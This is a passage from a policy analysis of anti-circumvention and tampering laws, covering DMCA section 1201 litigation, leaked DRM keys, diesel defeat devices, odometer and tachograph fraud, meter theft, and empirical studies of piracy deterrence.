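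In *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024), Judge Pillard, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the argument that Section 1201 restricts too much speech to stand. To strike down a whole law on that ground, a court must find that its unconstitutional uses greatly outweigh its legitimate ones. Pillard wrote that Section 1201 regulates conduct, and that much of this conduct, such as repairing a smart alarm clock, expresses nothing. The breadth that critics dislike therefore helped the law survive. She also rejected the argument that the Librarian of Congress acts as a censor when granting exemptions, since the process applies to repairers as well as film-makers.

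Pillard left speakers free to show that section 1201 is unconstitutional in a particular case. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Rejects DMCA Constitutional Challenge Because Apparently Fair Use Means Nothing* (2024) accused the court of accepting Hollywood's view that nothing would get published without copyright. Pillard had written that if people could pirate every work by circumvention, soon "nothing worth reading would be published electronically". That prediction is hard to reconcile with the huge trade in films and books whose locks people broke long ago, though her ruling would probably stand without it.

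In February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, made it harder for publishers to claim First Amendment protection for code. Defense Distributed publishes files for making guns on 3D printers, and a 2018 New Jersey law forbids giving such files to unlicensed people in the state. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. A publisher must first show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas, which depends on the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, and why. Defense Distributed lost its challenge because its complaint did not explain what its files did or expressed.

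Under that approach, a key posted without comment would probably have a weak claim to protection, and the same key in a research paper a stronger one. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to resolve what it calls a split between the appeals courts. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, and the justices had not announced a decision by the start of December, according to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026).

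### Four attempts at suppression

**DeCSS, 1999–2004** The film industry sent warning letters to many sites that had posted DeCSS, but some refused to remove it. The studios then won their injunction against Corley in August 2000. Norwegian prosecutors charged Jon Johansen, the teenager who had first released the program, but courts in Oslo acquitted him in January 2003 and again that December. DeCSS remained easy to find throughout.

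A 32-character key to AACS, the encryption on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, leaked early in 2007. In April the consortium that licensed AACS began demanding that websites remove the key. When the news site Digg complied on May 1, its users posted the key so many times that Digg stopped removing it the same day. A Google search for the key found 9,410 pages that afternoon, nearly 300,000 the next morning and about 700,000 by the end of the week.

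If each publisher was responsible for ten of those pages, the consortium would have had to sue 70,000 publishers, nearly three times as many defendants as DirecTV sued. It does not appear to have sued any of them. Instead, it changed the key on new discs, but a key that worked on those discs was online before the end of May.

Somebody anonymously posted the HDCP master key in September 2010, and Intel, which had developed HDCP, soon confirmed that it was genuine. The master key could generate keys for any number of devices, so blocking individual device keys no longer helped. Intel did not know whom to sue and made no serious attempt to remove the key from the internet, but it said it would take legal action against anyone who used the key to build a circumvention device.

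George Hotz, an American programmer, published the PlayStation 3 key in early January 2011, and Sony sued him on January 11. Judge Illston, who had ruled against 321 Studios, ordered him to take it down and hand over his storage devices. The court also let Sony obtain records of who had visited his website. In February, one of Sony's marketing accounts reposted the key on Twitter by mistake.

Hotz settled in April without admitting wrongdoing. He accepted a permanent injunction and agreed to pay $10,000 for each breach, up to $250,000. The settlement bound him, but other people still had the key. Sony got more practical protection from a software update in March, which made newer versions of the console's software resistant to the published key.

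### Do these laws deter security researchers?

The best-known threat arose from a contest in 2000, when the Secure Digital Music Initiative, an industry group, invited the public to defeat its proposed protections for music. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues did so. In April 2001 a music-industry lawyer warned them that presenting their results could lead to action under the DMCA, and they withdrew their paper from a conference.

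The industry then denied that it had intended to sue. Felten's team went to court to establish its right to publish and presented the paper in August, and a judge dismissed the case in November because no real threat remained. In July, American agents had arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov after he gave a talk about the weaknesses of e-book protection. Prosecutors later agreed to drop the charges against him, and a jury acquitted his employer, which had sold a program for removing the protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* pointed out that neither man's case had produced a definitive interpretation of the law, so other researchers remained unsure what it allowed.

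Some researchers chose to keep quiet. In August 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had found serious flaws in HDCP but would not publish them, because he feared legal action when he travelled to the United States. Another group published an analysis of HDCP's weaknesses within months. In 2005 Felten and his student Alex Halderman discovered that copy protection on Sony BMG's music CDs created security holes in customers' computers. They spent several weeks consulting lawyers, and somebody else revealed the problem first. Green told the court that he had not investigated certain devices because he feared liability.

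These accounts are good evidence that the law delayed or suppressed some findings, but not of how many. In a survey for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, published in 2016, 60% of researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a manufacturer to disclose a flaw. However, the question covered every kind of legal threat and asked about intentions rather than abandoned projects. The risk under section 1201 has probably fallen since then because the exemption for good-faith security research has broadened.

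The law also deters the wrong people. Ferguson worked under his own name and had a career and travel plans to protect, so he did not publish his findings. The person who leaked the HDCP master key nine years later stayed anonymous and had much less to fear. A manufacturer that frightens away researchers may therefore learn about a flaw only when somebody exploits it.

### What a court can still reach

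After publication, a court can still act against people who build a product or business on the published information. In the clearest example, the HDCP master key had been public for twelve years when Huang lost his case, but that did not entitle him to sell a device that defeated HDCP. A court can interfere with the parts supply, bank account and advertising that a manufacturer needs.

Installers are legally exposed for similar reasons. Anyone who charges to apply a published key to other people's machines is selling a banned service, and must be as easy for customers to find as the modchip sellers were. Online services can be harder to classify. Yout, a website that lets users save YouTube videos, sued for a ruling that it was legal and lost in the lower court. TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court’s Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees* reported in spring 2026 that the appeals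 court had yet to decide whether YouTube's system counts as a protected measure.

Hosts often remove material without a court order because they have little reason to risk a lawsuit over a user's file. In 2020 GitHub took down youtube-dl, the program Yout's service relies on, after a complaint from the record industry. It restored the program a few weeks later, after hearing from developers and learning more about how it worked, according to GitHub's *Yout amicus* (2023). Removal makes a tool harder for casual users to find, but anyone who has already downloaded it can upload it elsewhere.

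Courts can also act against a foreign seller through the businesses that serve it. In 2014 a New York judge ordered the Chinese maker of DVDFab, a disc-copying program, to stop selling it in the United States, and told the companies that provided its web addresses and payment services to stop serving the seller. The seller moved to new addresses, and the AACS consortium had to go back to court the following year.

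Commercial users are easier to catch than households. A company that applies a published key to hundreds of its own machines leaves invoices and work orders, and any employee who knows about it may report it. A company might escape liability under section 1201 if someone else had already removed the lock, as in *MGE*, but the key's availability on the internet is no defense for a company that uses it.

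## Do tampering bans keep emissions controls, odometers, tachographs and meters intact?

A tampering ban is a law against altering a device that a regulator relies on. Section 1201 protects locks that a company chose to install, but most tampering bans protect devices that the law requires, such as a diesel truck's exhaust filter. The bans work in much the same way everywhere. A seal or software check is supposed to reveal interference, inspectors examine the device from time to time, and anyone who has altered it faces a penalty.

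Tampering bans have had widely varying results. Americans removed the emissions controls from about 15% of the heavy diesel pickups that had them, while Belgium has nearly eliminated odometer fraud in domestic sales. The size of the penalty explains little of that difference.

### Diesel pickups

The US Clean Air Act bans removing a vehicle's emissions controls. It also bans making, selling or installing a defeat device, which is hardware or software that switches off or weakens those controls. Owners have motives to break the law because the controls cost money to maintain and removing them can improve fuel economy and power.

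In a full removal, or "delete", a mechanic usually takes out the filters and catalysts, then loads new engine software called a "tune". The tune stops the truck's onboard diagnostic system from detecting that anything is missing, so the warning light stays off and an inspector who relies on the system will find no fault.

The Environmental Protection Agency's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimated that owners had deleted the emissions controls on 557,478 heavy pickups between 2009 and 2019. Investigators could not inspect the trucks, so they counted sales of engine software, known as tunes. They treated each sale as one truck because tune manufacturers generally lock each tune to one vehicle. From sales records, investigators confirmed 352,109 deletes, or about 9% of the 3.8 million registered diesel pickups from model year 2003 or later.

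The agency extrapolated the other 205,369, which raised the total from 9% to 15%. Where it had records only from a distributor, it assumed that this distributor made 25%, 50% or 75% of the product's sales, depending on how many others sold it. If a distributor had sold 1,000 tunes and the agency put its share at half, the estimate would include 2,000 trucks.

The figure could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out 12 product lines the agency had no data on, as well as trucks that had new software but kept their filters. But the shares were guesses, and the agency compared eleven years of deletes with the trucks registered in a single year. It warned that the report was not an estimate of how common tampering is nationally. An EPA employee later suggested that the rate could be as high as 40% of all diesel trucks, counting other models, partial tampering and undiscovered sellers. An analyst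 in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report Overview with Seth Gerhart* said that no one really knows how widespread the problem is.

Even the lower figure matters a great deal for air quality, because in the agency's tests a deleted pickup emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide as an intact one. About half of the deletes happened within a truck's first three years, so worn-out parts can't be the main reason.

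### What the sellers paid

The EPA concentrated on manufacturers, dealers and repair shops, much as prosecutors did with modchips. In 2020 the maximum civil penalty was $4,819 for each defeat device. Rudy's Performance Parts, a North Carolina company, and its owner Aaron Rudolf sold or installed more than 250,000 of them. At that rate, the maximum penalty would have been $1.2 billion. They agreed to pay a $7 million civil penalty and $3 million in criminal fines, which is at most $40 per device.

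Smaller businesses sometimes paid far more per violation. Apex Diesel Performance, a Pennsylvania shop, settled for $34,109.80 over 29 vehicles, according to AI Analytics, a site that republishes EPA records. That is $1,176 per vehicle, about 29 times Rudy's rate.

From 2020 to 2023, EPA made defeat devices a national priority. Its *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* lists 172 civil cases with penalties totalling $55.5 million, and 17 criminal cases that led to a total of 54 months of imprisonment. By comparison, one seller of console modchips, Gary Bowser, was sentenced to 40 months. Large settlements continued after that period, including one for $7.4 million described in EPA's *Meyer Distributing Clean Air Act Settlement Summary*.

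Nobody knows how much tampering this prevented. When the EPA Office of Inspector General asked for evidence of success, the official in charge pointed out that defeat devices had become harder to find through search engines. The inspectors noted that the agency cannot stop people from driving trucks they have already altered. States may be able to, but many lack the legal authority, the training or the data.

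### When the manufacturer cheats

Volkswagen installed its defeat device at the factory. The company programmed about 590,000 diesel cars sold in the United States to detect an official emissions test and run their emissions controls fully only during the test. Regulators had been testing the cars in laboratories, the conditions the software was designed to detect. The discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust on the open road.

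Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. That is about $7,300 per car, not counting the much larger cost of buying cars back and compensating owners. Volkswagen could pay such a sum, and it could not walk away from the American market because it had factories, dealers and a brand to protect. American prosecutors charged its former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but he remained in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

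The threat of penalties on this scale did not deter Volkswagen, probably because its managers thought they were unlikely to be caught. They knew how the official test worked and could design around it.

### The United States stops prosecuting

In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for disabling emissions controls on diesel trucks. On January 21, 2026, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered federal prosecutors to drop their pending criminal cases over defeat devices and bring no more. Guillén (2026) notes in *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'* that Trump's first administration had instead stepped up enforcement. Within a month of the order, prosecutors had dismissed more than a dozen cases, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering*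 (2026).

The Justice Department publicly justified the decision by citing sound enforcement principles, efficient use of resources and the danger of "overcriminalization". The legal argument behind the decision came from Tracy Coiteux, a repair-shop owner in Washington State whom a jury had convicted in 2024. The Clean Air Act's vehicle provisions set only civil penalties, so prosecutors had relied on another part of the Act, which makes it a crime to tamper with a "monitoring device" that the Act requires someone to maintain.

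Coiteux replied that nobody has a legal duty to maintain a truck's diagnostic system, and that the system reports faults but does not measure pollution. Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Vehicle Emissions Tampering* (2025) added that the prosecutors' reading would, strangely, make it a civil violation to remove a filter but a felony to disable the light that warns it is missing. Savage (2025), a defence lawyer, told Congress that such prosecutions had "weaponized and distorted" environmental law.

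The result is strange, but it had not persuaded the courts. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2024) upheld the charges against Coiteux, and other trial courts followed. An internal EPA memo seen by CBS News argued that the law does require these systems to be maintained, because Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use as well as when new. Andy Mergen, a former appellate lawyer at the department, doubted that it had followed its usual rigorous process before effectively confessing error in a case it had won.

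No appeals court settled the matter. The Ninth Circuit sent Coiteux's case back at the government's request, and the trial judge dismissed it with prejudice in March 2026, which bars prosecutors from bringing it again, according to the docket in NACDL's *United States v. Coiteux et al*.

Tamperers still face civil liability. At the end of March the EPA settled with Northwest Autohaus, a repair business, over removed controls and defeat devices. A later administration could also revive criminal charges within the five-year limitation period, and many states have their own bans. But federal civil enforcement has also weakened. The federal government filed only 16 lawsuits against polluters of all kinds in the first year of President Trump's second term, 76% fewer than in President Biden's first year, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Declining Environmental Enforcement in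 Trump's Second Term* (2026).

Sellers who had already been punished also benefited. In March a court ended Rudy's probation early and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to Sidley, Rudy's law firm. Guillén (2026) reported in *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* that Trump pardoned nine more people in July, including Rudolf and a man who had kept selling defeat devices after an EPA warning. Trump described their crimes as "fixing their car".

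*Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) quotes Laura Kate Bender of the American Lung Association as saying that standards are "only as good as their enforcement". Will Humble, a former Arizona health official, pointed out in the same article that the administration had weakened the law without changing any rules. In the earlier inequality, the statutory penalty stayed the same while the chance of a prison sentence fell almost to zero in a day. A seller who expects such reversals, or a pardon, will discount the threat even in years when prosecutors are active.

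A presidential memorandum of June 29, *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix*, told the EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles to their original configuration. Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026) found that the memorandum and the guidance that followed added little, because the agency has tolerated such repairs since 1974. Marquette's *Trump directs rollback of emissions penalties for those who fix cars* (2026) described the memorandum as an attempt to reduce enforcement.

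The more important change is the EPA's July 2026 proposal to abolish the "derate", an automatic cut in a truck's top speed that requires no inspector or court. Modern diesels need exhaust fluid to break down nitrogen oxides. If the driver ignores a warning about the emissions system, software can reduce the top speed to as little as five miles an hour, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *DOJ, EPA Clarify Stance on Diesel Vehicles Under the CAA*. The proposal was a relief to truckers who find the derate troublesome, as *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule* (Wolfe, 2026) indicates.

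Eight environmental groups objected in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026). They calculated that if only 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, total nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy vehicles could be as much as 38% higher between 2027 and 2055. The 2% is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out the tampering that derates can encourage. An honest owner whose truck slows to a crawl because of a faulty sensor has a reason to pay for a delete. Even so, without derates a driver would have little immediate reason to refill the tank.

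### Odometers

Winding back an odometer makes a used car look less worn and raises its price. American federal law has banned this since 1972. Offenders can go to prison for up to three years, and a cheated buyer can sue for three times the loss or $10,000, whichever is greater.

The US road safety regulator estimated in 2002 that about 3.5% of cars had their odometers rolled back in their first eleven years, or some 452,000 cases a year, each costing the buyer about $2,300. Carfax, which sells vehicle histories, more recently estimated that over two million cars on American roads have false readings, which is less than 1% of all vehicles. That doesn't prove that fraud has fallen, because Carfax can detect a rollback only if the new reading contradicts an older one. Cheap tools can also roll back digital odometers by rewriting the number through the car's diagnostic port.

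Estimates for Europe are higher. In a 2018 resolution, the European Parliament cited studies suggesting that sellers had tampered with the odometers of 5–12% of used cars sold within a country and 30–50% of those sold across borders. A car's records often stay behind when it is exported, so the buyer has nothing to check the odometer reading against.

Germany and Belgium took different approaches. Germany made odometer tampering a crime in 2005, punishable by up to a year in prison. German police and motoring groups still estimated afterwards that about a third of used cars had false readings. The estimate is rough, but it gives little reason to think the criminal penalty worked.

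Belgium introduced a shared record of car mileage in 2006. Garages, tyre fitters and inspection stations must report the reading whenever they work on a car, and anyone selling a used car must give the buyer a certificate, called a Car-Pass, that lists the dated readings. The organisation that runs the system now finds suspicious readings in well under 1% of cars with a purely Belgian history. The rate is several times higher for imports, whose earlier readings are often missing.

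The Car-Pass works mainly by removing the benefit of tampering. If a certificate shows 140,000 kilometres in March and the dashboard shows 90,000 in June, buyers will be put off even if the police never find out. A determined cheat can still wind back the odometer before each visit to a garage, so that every recorded figure is false but consistent. That takes years of planning, often by someone who doesn't yet know when the car will be sold.

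EU law requires inspectors to record mileage at periodic roadworthiness tests. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed that garages throughout the EU also report readings to national databases.

### Tachographs

A tachograph records when a lorry or coach is moving, so officials can check whether its driver has taken the required rest. EU rules generally limit driving to nine hours a day. Tampering lets a haulier work each driver longer and undercut honest competitors, but tired drivers endanger themselves and everyone else on the road.

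A tachograph detects the lorry's movement through a sensor on the gearbox. For years the simplest way to cheat was to put a strong magnet next to the sensor, which made the tachograph record a rest while the lorry was travelling at 90 kilometres an hour. More elaborate devices alter the signal electronically and can be switched on and off from the cab. Approved workshops must seal the equipment and inspect it at least every two years, but a driver can remove a magnet before the inspection.

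Roadside checks are harder to prepare for. EU countries must check at least 3% of the days that drivers work, partly at the roadside and partly at company premises. Since the end of 2024, an officer who stops a lorry has been able to demand records for that day and the previous 56. A recorded rest that coincides with a fuel receipt or toll payment 300 kilometres away is strong evidence of fraud. The haulier then risks losing its operating licence, which would cost it far more than most fines.

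New lorries have carried "smart" tachographs since June 2019. These use satellite positioning to check the gearbox sensor's readings of the vehicle's movement, and they record an event when the two disagree. They can also send a short list of warning signs by radio to roadside officers while the lorry is moving. Officers may use this only to decide which lorries to stop, not to issue automatic fines. A second version, compulsory in new vehicles since August 2023, records border crossings and can use authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites, which are harder to fake.

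These features make using a magnet much riskier, but nobody appears to have published an EU-wide tampering rate based on random checks. Such a rate can't be calculated from roadside statistics because officers pick out suspicious vehicles. Better targeting would increase the share of stopped lorries found to have been tampered with, even if tampering were declining.

### Electricity meters

Customers can steal electricity by running a wire around the meter, slowing it with a magnet or paying someone to reprogram it. Utilities in rich countries usually estimate that 1% or 2% of the power they supply is stolen, but the share can be many times higher elsewhere.

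The utility has a great advantage over a vehicle inspector because it knows how much electricity it sent. If a transformer supplies 100 units to a street and the meters there add up to 70, something is wrong even if every seal looks perfect. Some of the gap is power lost in the wires, but the utility can investigate where the gap is unusually large. Remote metering makes the comparison much faster because the utility can read all the meters at the same moment instead of once a month.

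North Delhi Power, which took over part of the Indian capital's network in 2002, initially lost 53% of its power to theft, inefficient wiring and unpaid bills. By 2009 it was losing about 15%. The company had installed electronic meters and read those of its largest customers remotely, but it had also replaced old equipment and improved its billing, so the meters account for only part of the drop.

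Remotely read meters can be tampered with too. In 2010 the FBI warned that people in Puerto Rico were paying $300 to $1,000 to have smart meters reprogrammed to record less power. It believed former employees of the manufacturer, among others, were doing the work. The altered meters looked normal from outside, and because they were read remotely, nobody had to visit them. The FBI thought the losses might reach $400 million a year.

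Technology also helps less where the utility cannot send staff. In parts of Rio de Janeiro that armed gangs control, the electricity company may know that a neighbourhood is stealing power but be unable to disconnect it.

### What goes with low tampering

| Device | Estimated tampering | Check that the owner does not control | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel pickups, US | About 15%, from sales records | Little, because the software hides the change | Modest civil penalties, mostly for sellers |
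| Odometers, Germany | Perhaps a third, a rough police estimate | No compulsory shared record | Up to one year in prison |
| Odometers, Belgium | Well under 1% of domestic cars | Readings from every garage visit | The car loses value |
| Tachographs, EU | Unknown | Satellite data, receipts and roadside stops | Fines and possible loss of licence |
| Electricity meters, rich countries | About 1–2% of power | Supply measured at the transformer | Back-payment, prosecution or disconnection |

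These rates measure different things, and countries that keep good records also find more of the tampering that remains, so comparing the rates can't establish causes. Still, tampering tends to be low where an independent record can expose a false reading and where owners face consequences when they want something, such as a buyer or a continued supply of power. Prison terms alone seem much less effective. The American diesel system combined high theoretical penalties with a check that relied on the truck's own software, which was the first thing people changed when they disabled the emissions controls.

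An AI chip that reports its own location has the same weakness if its owner can alter the report. Timing the chip's replies to trusted servers would be more like the utility's transformer reading, because the measurement comes from outside. But the Belgian system also relies on thousands of garages that have no stake in any particular sale. A government hiding its chips could order the local inspectors, the data centre and the power company to supply consistent false records.

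## How much circumvention and piracy does the law deter?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much circumvention the law prevents. Utilities can detect electricity theft by comparing a transformer's output with customers' metered use, but there is no equivalent measurement for modified consoles or unlocked chips. A hobbyist who modifies a console and keeps it offline doesn't appear in any statistics, and neither does one who considered it and decided the legal risk was too great. Chip smuggling is hard to estimate for the same reason.

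Even an accurate count of circumvention and piracy would not separate the law's effect from other changes at the time. Australia's stricter ban took effect in January 2007, between the Australian launches of Nintendo's Wii in December 2006 and Sony's PlayStation 3 in March 2007. If modchip sales fell that year, the law might have been the cause, but so might the new consoles, which old modchips didn't fit.

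The usual way to estimate the law's effect is to compare a country that changed its law with a similar country that has no law against circumvention, but few countries without one remain. Quintais and Poort (2019), in *The Decline of Online Piracy*, studied thirteen countries in Europe, Asia and the Americas and found that all of them restricted circumvention to some extent, even Brazil and Thailand, which had not joined the WIPO Copyright Treaty at the time.

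The best causal evidence comes from file sharing, the unlicensed exchange of music and films over the internet. *Piracy Landscape Study* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2020) reviews the research on enforcement, but none of the enforcement studies it discusses tested an anti-circumvention law or dealt with hardware. People who download a pirated film usually get a copy that someone else has already unlocked, so they infringe copyright without circumventing anything. Their behaviour is still a useful guide to how ordinary people respond to a small risk of punishment.

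### What court opinions can show

*An Empirical Study of the DMCA's Anti-Circumvention Provisions*, by Asay, is the fullest account of section 1201 in court. He searched a large legal database and found 209 opinions from late 1998 to early 2022 in which a federal court applied the section, or about nine a year. Only 17 of them came from appeals courts.

Nearly half of the opinions, 97, concerned software. Another 57 concerned films and television, and Dish Network brought about half of those cases. Only two concerned music, although fear of music piracy had helped persuade Congress to pass the law. Asay suggests that software cases are the most common because so many products contain software, which lets manufacturers use section 1201 against competitors, as Chamberlain and Lexmark tried to do.

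The two sides were often unevenly matched. A business was among the plaintiffs in 89% of the opinions, and an individual was among the defendants in more than 57%. Many of the businesses sued were one-person companies. About 22% of the opinions dealt with requests for default judgment, usually because the defendant had not responded, compared with about 5% in other copyright litigation.

| Opinions | Plaintiff won | Defendant won | Plaintiff won, without defaults | Defendant won, without defaults |
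|---|---|---|---|---|
| All courts | 69% | 34% | 60% | 43.5% |
| Ninth Circuit | 81% | 24% | 76% | 30% |
| All other circuits | 59% | 42% | 49.5% | 53% |

Some rows add up to more than 100% because Asay counted a few opinions as wins for both sides. He also counted procedural victories, such as defeating a motion to dismiss, as wins. In contested cases outside the Ninth Circuit, defendants won slightly more often than plaintiffs. Asay suspects that plaintiffs do better in the Ninth Circuit because its courts, following *MDY*, do not require any link to copyright infringement.

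Plaintiffs won in 140 of the civil opinions. Courts granted an injunction in 53% of these and statutory damages in 37%, but never awarded damages for proven losses. In about 39% the plaintiff received no remedy, mostly because the case was still at an early stage. Damages awards varied widely. One court awarded more than $215 million against a company and its founder. In another case Craigslist asked for between $575 million and $7.2 billion, and the judge awarded about $1 million, partly because that seemed enough of a deterrent.

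These 209 opinions leave out many disputes. Judges seldom write an opinion when the parties settle or a jury decides, and most criminal defendants plead guilty, which helps explain why only three of the opinions involved criminal penalties. Asay also excluded rulings that dealt only with the size of damages or the wording of an indictment. Nearly all of DirecTV's lawsuits against viewers, which it brought chiefly under other statutes, ended without a notable ruling. If a warning letter persuades a shop to stop selling modchips, no lawsuit is filed.

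The low number of opinions could mean that few people break section 1201 because it deters them, or that copyright owners rarely enforce it. Asay takes the first possibility seriously. Parties who agree on who would win tend to settle, so a clear law could discourage both violations and lawsuits. But the Ninth Circuit, which arguably has the clearest rule, produced nearly half of all the opinions. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because many software companies are based there and would sue there anyway. We can also learn less from the opinions about people who obey the law than about people who get sued.

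### A Swedish law that worked for six months

On April 1, 2009, a new Swedish law made file sharing riskier. A copyright owner who had evidence against an internet address could ask a court to make the internet provider identify the customer. Norway and Finland made no such change, so economists could compare Sweden with them.

Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, used difference-in-differences, which assumes that without the law Sweden would have followed the same trend as its neighbours. In a hypothetical example, if traffic grew by 10% in Norway and Finland but fell by 5% in Sweden, the method would attribute the 15-percentage-point gap to the law.

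Adermon and Liang found that the law reduced internet traffic by 16% and increased music sales by 36% over the first six months. They used total traffic because nobody could observe illegal downloads directly. If file sharing made up half of all traffic, a 16% fall in the total would mean a 32% fall in file sharing. After six months the effects had almost disappeared, which Adermon and Liang attribute to weak enforcement.

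*Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010), an earlier draft by Adermon and Liang, reports that traffic dropped by 40% overnight when the law took effect. Five audiobook publishers asked for a customer's identity that day, but the case went to appeal, as did the few that followed. By October 2010 no provider had handed over a name under the law. Several providers had also promised to delete the records that would identify their customers.

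In the earlier inequality, the legal penalty, *F*, stayed the same throughout. People's estimate of the chance of punishment, *p*, seems to have jumped in April and then fallen as they noticed that nobody was being punished. The law may not have caused all of the initial fear, because a Swedish court convicted four operators of The Pirate Bay, a leading file-sharing site, in the same month.

American record companies had similarly frightened file sharers in 2003 by suing individuals. According to Quintais and Poort, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked more than 2,000 people and found that most heavy sharers cut the number of files they offered, typically by 90%, while lighter sharers typically cut theirs by two-thirds. People who had carried on sharing became more active again after a court made it harder for the companies to obtain sharers' names. Some of the apparent reduction may have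 come from people moving to networks the researchers could not see.

France's 2009 law, known as HADOPI, gave repeat infringers two warnings before they risked losing their internet connection. Danaher and colleagues report that iTunes sales in France rose by 22–25% compared with sales in other countries. The increase was largest for the most heavily pirated kinds of music, which supports their view that the law caused it. But the rise began while Parliament was still debating the bill, before anyone could receive a warning.

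The reviewers were assessing their own study here. Quintais and Poort object that nobody can separate the French law's effect from that of the accompanying education campaign. McKenzie, whose work also appears in the review, found no increase in cinema revenue after six countries introduced similar laws. Danaher and colleagues suggest piracy may have cost those cinemas too little for the laws to make a difference.

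### Blocking one site or nineteen

Governments have also tried to make pirated films harder to find. When Dutch internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, Poort and colleagues found no lasting decrease in piracy. Germany shut down Kino.to, a site that linked to pirated films, but Aguiar and colleagues found that its users moved to other sites and that new sites appeared.

Evidence from Britain helps explain these failures. Danaher and colleagues report that blocking The Pirate Bay alone in 2012 did not increase legal viewing. In November 2013 the courts ordered providers to block 19 video piracy sites at once, and former users of those sites then made 8% more visits to paid streaming services. Blocking another 53 sites increased such visits by 7–12%. The films remained online and anyone with a little technical knowledge could get around the blocks, but finding a working site had become enough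 of a nuisance that some people turned to paid services. Buyers in the hypothetical modchip market likewise gave up only when every seller had gone.

Closing one very large supplier may also work for a while. In January 2012 American authorities shut down Megaupload, which stored huge numbers of pirated files. Danaher and Smith compared countries where the site had been popular with countries where it had not, and estimated that the shutdown increased digital film revenue by 6.5–8.5%. But their data ended after 18 weeks, and Quintais and Poort think the benefit lasted only until users found other suppliers. Peukert and colleagues found that the shutdown increased cinema revenue for the biggest films but reduced it for the smallest, possibly because they lost the free publicity that piracy gave them.

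### Enforcement or better legal services?

Quintais and Poort, whose research Google funded, concluded that affordable legal services rather than enforcement had reduced piracy. They surveyed nearly 35,000 people in 2017 and compared the European results with earlier surveys. The share of people using pirated material had fallen in every European country they studied except Germany. Higher-income countries tended to have fewer pirates per legal customer.

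Danaher and colleagues, writing for the US Patent and Trademark Office, concluded that enforcement can work if people believe they may be caught, or if the authorities block enough sites at once. Each side nevertheless accepts much of the other's evidence. Danaher and colleagues report that piracy of ABC's television programmes fell by 25% after the network put them on Hulu, then a free streaming service. Quintais and Poort accept that blocking many sites at once reduced piracy in Britain.

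Most enforcement studies cover the months after a sudden change, while the surveys cover a trend over several years. A law could increase music sales for half a year, as Sweden's did, and still have little to do with a decline in piracy over a decade. Swedish surveys suggest that legal music services and the law both contributed. Among people who said in 2010 that they were downloading less than a year earlier, 56% gave the music service Spotify as a reason and 34% gave the new law.

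The main disagreement is over whether better legal services are enough without enforcement, and the case against enforcement looks weaker on this question. Quintais and Poort point to Spain, which has many enforcement measures but more piracy than its income would predict. But Spain may have adopted those measures because it had so much piracy. The surveys also cannot show what would have happened without enforcement measures, since all thirteen countries had plenty of them.

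In an experiment by de Matos and colleagues, a telecommunications company gave randomly chosen customers free access to a large streaming service. According to Danaher and colleagues, those customers watched more legal video, but their overall use of BitTorrent, a common file-sharing system, did not change. Even among households whose tastes closely matched what the service offered, the likelihood of using BitTorrent fell by only 18%. The experiment covered one service with a limited catalogue, but it suggests that many pirates will not stop just because a legal alternative is free.

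A similar caution applies to the surveys, because in most of the European countries the number of pirates fell while the amount of pirated material consumed per person rose for most types of content. Better services seem to have won over casual pirates and left a smaller, more committed group.

Of the studies in the review, Zhang's comes closest to testing a technical measure. Record labels removed the copying restrictions from their iTunes downloads at different times, which let Zhang compare the labels. Sales rose by 10% after the removal, mostly because of less popular albums. For those songs, at least, the restrictions appear to have put off more paying customers than they gained.

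### The chance of being caught

The certainty of punishment seems to deter file sharers more than its severity, as with ordinary crime, though the evidence is weaker than in Nagin's review. Watson, Zizzo and Fleming (2015), in *Determinants of Unlawful File Sharing*, gathered 206 studies of why people share files. Five of the seven studies that tested the chance of being caught against self-reported file sharing found a link. Only two of the six that tested the severity of the punishment did.

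For attitudes, the pattern was reversed. The severity of the penalty was linked to people's opinions of file sharing in four of five studies, and the chance of being caught in three of seven. A heavy penalty may persuade people that an act is wrong without stopping them from doing it. But the studies are few, and most relied on people's own accounts of illegal behaviour.

Watson and colleagues also found nine studies that compared countries and linked stronger intellectual property laws to less piracy. Richer countries tend to have stronger laws, so the studies cannot easily separate the effect of the laws from the effect of wealth. Their piracy figures also came from industry groups that campaign for stricter laws.

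In several surveys, more people worried about computer viruses than about legal trouble. A virus is more likely and more immediate than a lawsuit, as a console ban is for someone who uses a modchip. The Swedish results are probably the best evidence in this field that the certainty of punishment deters people, because people's behaviour changed twice while the penalty stayed the same.

### Do these findings apply to firms?

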